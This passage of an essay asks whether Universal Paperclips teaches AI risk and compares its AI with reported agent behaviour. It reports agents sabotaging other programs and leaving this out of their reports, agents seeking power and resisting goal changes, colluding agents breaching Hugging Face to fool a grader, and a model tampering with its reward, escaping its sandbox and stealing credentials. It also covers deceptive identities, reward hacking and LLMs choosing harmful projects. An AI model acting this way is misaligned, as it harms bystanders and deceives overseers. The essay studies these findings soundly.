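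Zhao and colleagues also compared the three groups directly, adjusting for earlier scores. Readers finished 0.01 below people with the interactive lesson, and people with no lesson finished 0.04 below them. Chance could explain either gap. The interactive lesson looked better for some skills, such as proposing solutions on two of the topics, while text looked better for spotting the problem with a dataset.

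The evidence that learning transferred between topics is weaker than it first appears. For three of the four interactive lessons, people scored about as well on topics they hadn't studied as on the topic they had, which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that the learning had spread. But people who had learned nothing might also have scored equally on both. The amount of clicking and scrolling had little or no connection with improvement, which gives little reason to expect a clicker game to teach through repetition alone.

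A good test also has to detect mistakes that a game teaches. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a game about generative AI, played in six rounds of seven minutes. Graders marked each player's understanding before and after the game as accurate, missing or flawed, so they could record when a player went from having no idea to having a wrong one. That may have happened to the interviewer who thought the Drifters were alien races, and it might happen to someone who finishes Lantz's game believing that every AI would hate people.

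*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026) describes a smaller project with a good way to check whether learning carries over. At a summer workshop, 16 girls aged 13 to 18 played two games about bias. Before one of the games, they judged AI-generated pictures of doctors and nurses. Afterward they judged pictures of executives and executive assistants, so they couldn't just repeat their earlier answers.

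Other studies measure concern rather than understanding. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at an event at Harvard estimated, before and after it, the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They also rated whether reducing that risk should be a global priority. A person's estimate could rise because they followed the argument or just because they found the event alarming, and these answers don't distinguish the two.

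Vivid experiences can make a danger feel near without changing what people think about it. In the two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to imagine themselves in a future episode. Two long-term risks then felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's account, with moderate differences of 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes was less reliable. Players who feel real grief as they dismantle the last drones may have had a similar experience, but that wouldn't show that they could explain the AI's reasons.

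### A test for Universal Paperclips

Researchers could test the game with methods from these studies. They would use the Harvard survey's question about how much of the argument people had heard before to select participants who know little about AI risk. One group would play to the end, and another would only read a short account of the whole plot, without Bostrom's reasoning. If the players then did better than the readers, the difference would come from playing.

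Half of each group should also answer a few questions afterward about why the AI acted as it did. Platz and Juettler used this kind of design with 293 secondary-school students to separate the effects of game mechanics from those of prompts to reflect. Comparing the two halves would show whether players reflect without being prompted, as Lantz hopes.

Two more groups would serve as controls. One would take only the tests, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The other would read a direct explanation of instrumental convergence, and if this group did no better, the questions would be at fault. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) similarly uses a packet of alarming articles to test whether a single reading session can shift opinions at all.

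The number of people depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need roughly

people in each group = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect as large as the 0.36 in *The As-If Machine* would require about 120 people in each of six groups, or 720 in total. If 240 of them played for seven hours at $12 an hour, the rate Zhao and colleagues aimed for, their pay would total about $20,000. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

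The questions should not mention paperclips. One could describe an AI whose only goal is to translate every book into Welsh, and ask what it would want more of. Another could add that its owners plan to switch it off on Friday, and ask whether that would matter to the AI and why. A good answer to the second question is that the AI can't translate books while it is off. An answer that the AI would be afraid or would hate its owners counts as flawed.

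Another question should have the opposite answer, to identify people who have learned only that AIs are dangerous. For example, would an AI whose only goal is to be switched off as soon as possible resist being switched off? It would have no reason to, so someone who expects it to resist has not understood the argument.

The question about Friday would be the most informative because players have never seen anyone try to switch an AI off, so they would have to reason from the goal to answer it. They could predict that the translator would collect processors and metal just by remembering what the AI did in the game.

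## Does the game's AI resemble the systems of 2025 and 2026?

The AI in *Universal Paperclips* has one goal, which never changes and which players know from the title. It plans as far ahead and waits as long as it needs to, and it writes a limerick before it learns to understand human language. By contrast, developers first train today's language models on an enormous amount of human writing, then train them further to act as assistants or as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Nobody can look up an agent's goal, so the best comparison is between what the AI does in the game and what researchers have seen agents do.

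### Language models in the paperclip factory

Some people have had language models play the game. *Can Current LLMs Be Trusted to Produce Paperclips Safely* describes a 2024 experiment in which a bot showed the game to OpenAI's GPT-4 as text and carried out its choices. At first the model never added a processor, even when the prompt encouraged it, and sometimes it repeatedly raised and lowered the price. The programmer then had it evaluate every available action and gave it notes on its earlier moves. With these changes, the model made 636,000 clips in about 40 minutes and bought Hypno Harmonics without questioning the ethics of the project.

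The programmer next told three models that the factory was real and offered them worse projects, such as starting a third world war to raise demand for paperclips. All three chose every such project within two attempts. When asked why they had chosen the war, they said they knew the factory wasn't real. For a harder test, the programmer told them they were connected to a working computer and should steal cryptocurrency keys. GPT-4 and GPT-4o tried to reach the keys in all five trials, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in all five. Each model had the same instruction to maximize paperclips, so the difference must have come from their training, whereas the AI in Lantz's game has nothing that competes with that instruction.

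The models of that period were also worse than the game's AI at working toward a goal for a long time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, and their performance often got worse over long runs, although some runs beat the human baseline. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that seven agents spent a week trying to complete as many games as possible and won none. This difference has since become much smaller. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working together on projects that lasted for days.

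### Taking what someone else is using

When the game's AI needs more matter, it takes the planet that people are living on. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHBENCH*, tested whether agents do something similar on a single computer. Each of their 268 cases begins with a program that is already doing useful work. An agent then receives a new task that needs the same resource. If the existing program uses an amount *A*, the new task needs *B* and the total available is *C*, they conflict when

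A + B > C

Other resources, such as a locked file or a meeting room, can serve only one user at a time. The researchers checked that the new task worked when the resource was free, failed while the other program held it, and worked again afterward.

The tests covered 30 combinations of 17 models and three programs that run agents. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the existing work failed. An AI judge read the records and found deliberate interference in 57.1% of runs, including some where the attempt didn't succeed. One agent needed a graphics chip to train a model, so it shut down the program that was using the chip and reported only that training was running. Another canceled a team's regular meeting to get the room for a client.

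The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered more often in those runs (68.5%) than in the others (36.1%). Asking them to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference by only seven percentage points. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final report.

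This is good evidence that an AI with a harmless task may, as in the game, knowingly damage something people care about because it is in the way. But these agents stopped once they had what the task needed. For a paperclip maximizer, *B* has no upper limit, so *A* + *B* is greater than *C* however little anyone else uses, and anyone who uses any matter is in its way. Xie and colleagues distinguish the interference they observed from evidence of a lasting power-seeking goal, and describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen.

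*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI agents seek more power than their tasks require. The researchers had seven leading models administer a Linux computer in a total of 2,800 tasks. A model asked to set up secure logins, for example, might also give itself permanent access. In some runs, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. After the researchers corrected for mistakes by their AI judges, the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. The judges detected every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so they probably missed few cases in the other runs.

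Together, the two studies suggest that agents often take what a task requires, even from somebody else, but seldom gather power for later. The game's AI does both. However, the tasks in both studies had a natural end, which gives an agent little reason to stock up, so the results can't show what the same models would do with a goal like "as many as possible". Azarm and colleagues also found that agents' resistance to having their goals changed was more pronounced than their power-seeking. Bostrom would have predicted such resistance, but in Lantz's game nobody tries to change the AI's goal.

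### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. A few days after the news came out, Miessler (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, called the incident "an actual instance" of the thought experiment, which Miessler describes as an AI technically doing what somebody asks but doing something harmful and unexpected along the way.

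METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published a fuller explanation in August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

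Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them and to fail anyone who had cheated, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. METR concluded that this, rather than a wish to steal answers, seemed to be the main reason for the attack. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day.

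The incident is closer to Bostrom's footnote about an AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips than to the full paperclip maximizer. OpenAI's agents also had a limited goal, passing a test, and they took extraordinary measures because they were uncertain whether their answers would count. One difference is that their uncertainty was about a grader rather than about paperclips.

The game would not have prepared anyone for the cooperation among OpenAI's agents. In its third stage, the player has to deal with probes that began as copies of one AI and turned against it. OpenAI's agents began separately, ran on several different models, and joined forces. METR found that some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Supervisors of real agents may have to worry about AIs that cooperate when they shouldn't.

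News reports often described the agents as having gone "rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. Another Techdirt writer, Mike Masnick, had argued a month earlier that the agents were literally following people's instructions to reach a goal by any means necessary. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

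By this standard, the AI in *Universal Paperclips* doesn't go rogue either, since it makes paperclips throughout the game. The objection is useful because "rogue" suggests a rebellion, and people watching for one may overlook an agent that is working hard on its assignment. But Masnick's description is too generous to the agents. METR reports that they joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside the scope of their tasks. They were pursuing a pass mark, which they knew was different from what they had been asked to do.

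### An AI that wants a good grade

A passing score is a natural goal for these systems because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score from an automatic grader. A model might therefore learn to pursue the score rather than what its users want. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which goal it has learned. Researchers can test this form of the inner alignment problem.

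Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested it by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The grader's influence is

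influence = share of promises broken when the grader rewards finishing − share broken when the grader rewards honesty

For a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, this was 78 percentage points (87% − 9%). For a version from earlier in the same training run, it was 16 points (40% − 24%). More training had made the model much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. Neither version had gone through safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but try to please the user in a chat.

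Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a model that seeks high scores for their own sake would edit the counter if it could. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic's researchers trained on tasks where cheating was possible, to see how bad the results could be. The model would tamper with its own reward function. In simulated tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Access to other computers was useful for getting a high score, as instrumental convergence would predict.

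A model may also please the grader to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues call such a model an instrumental reward-seeker. Lantz's AI is one throughout the first stage, while it still needs people's trust. The experiment with the promises can't distinguish such an AI from a model that values approval for its own sake, because the two act the same while a grader is present.

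AI agents have already tried to win people's trust in order to achieve other goals. Techdirt also describes an incident in which an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. Lantz's AI, by contrast, really does cure the diseases it gets credit for curing.

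Some models are bad at pursuing even the reward they can see. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave models text versions of small puzzles from AI safety research. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden score for what its designers wanted. In Boat Race, an agent is supposed to go around a track, collecting rewards from arrows on the way. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, which looks like clicking a button to make a number go up. Its visible reward averaged only 9.4, while a model that completed laps averaged 24.1, so an agent trying to maximize the reward would have gone around the track.

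Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The models got better at earning it but not at what the designers wanted, because they settled on a strategy that brought early reward and never found the safer one. The player of *Universal Paperclips* instead spends most of the clips on machines that will yield more later.

Another puzzle tested whether an agent would avoid being interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for something to collect. After the tile shut it down, the model wrote that the item "must have been picked up". A system that doesn't recognize an off switch has no reason to avoid it, so this result doesn't reassure us about systems that do recognize one. All the models in the study were weaker than the best ones available by late 2026.

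### Behavior that changes with training and setting

The AI in the game keeps the same goal throughout. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined whether a real model becomes steadily more inclined toward instrumental behavior during training. They tested 16 successive versions of the same small model on 76 scenarios, which covered behaviors such as evading shutdown and self-copying. An AI judge decided whether each answer showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

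| Version of the model | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning and preference training | 25% |
| Early in reinforcement learning | 46% |
| Final | 12% |

If reinforcement learning always pushed models toward becoming maximizers, the last figure should have been the highest. The result is weak evidence about AI in general, since it comes from one model family and from what the model wrote, not what it did. A second judge also agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. Still, the result does show that a model can become more inclined to reason this way and then less so during a single training run.

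A model's behavior can change without further training. Xie and colleagues compared runs in which the same model faced the same conflict through two different agent programs, Claude Code and OpenCode. In 17.9% of these comparisons, the model deliberately interfered in one program but not in the other. In one pair of runs, the model in Claude Code refused to shut down somebody else's work without permission, while in OpenCode it went ahead. A paperclip maximizer would also adapt its methods to its tools, but changing the software around it wouldn't make it more respectful of other people's work.

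### A factory with more than one goal

None of these experiments tests convergence directly. Such a test would require agents with very different goals in the same world. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) describes a test environment that could be adapted for this. Factorio is a game about mining raw materials and building ever larger factories, and here AI agents play it by writing short programs. In "open play", an agent starts in a new world with the instruction to build the largest factory possible. In "lab play", it has to manufacture one of 24 products, from iron ore to advanced research supplies.

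The best model of early 2025 completed only seven of the 24 lab tasks, though that figure is now well out of date. In open play, Hopkins and colleagues found that the more capable models invested heavily in research, although their instruction mentioned only the size of the factory. Research uses up products now so that the factory can grow faster later, and players of *Universal Paperclips* treat processors the same way.

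Lab play has the variety of goals that a test of convergence needs, but it gives agents enough equipment to finish and makes all the technology available from the start. They have no need to acquire anything. A better test would set the 24 goals in the open world. Nearly everything in Factorio requires metal and power, so it wouldn't mean much if all the agents collected some. Researchers could instead measure

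excess = resources gathered / resources the goal requires

An agent that has to make a hundred gears and then stops would score about 1. The argument for convergence would be stronger if agents with many different open-ended goals scored far above 1 and put the surplus into the same few things, such as mines, power and research. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The evidence supports the game's portrayal of an AI's methods better than its portrayal of an AI's goals. Real agents take resources that others are using, look for access they weren't given, and work for approval, without hating anyone. There is much less evidence for an AI with a single fixed goal that keeps gathering power long after its task is done.

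Players of *Universal Paperclips* can tell the AI's goal from the title, but the Hugging Face incident doesn't support the idea that people will know what a real AI's goal is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to find out what "motives" lie behind their agents' misbehavior and how training produced them. To work out what OpenAI's agents were after, the investigators spent six days at the company and used AI to help analyze more than a thousand transcripts.
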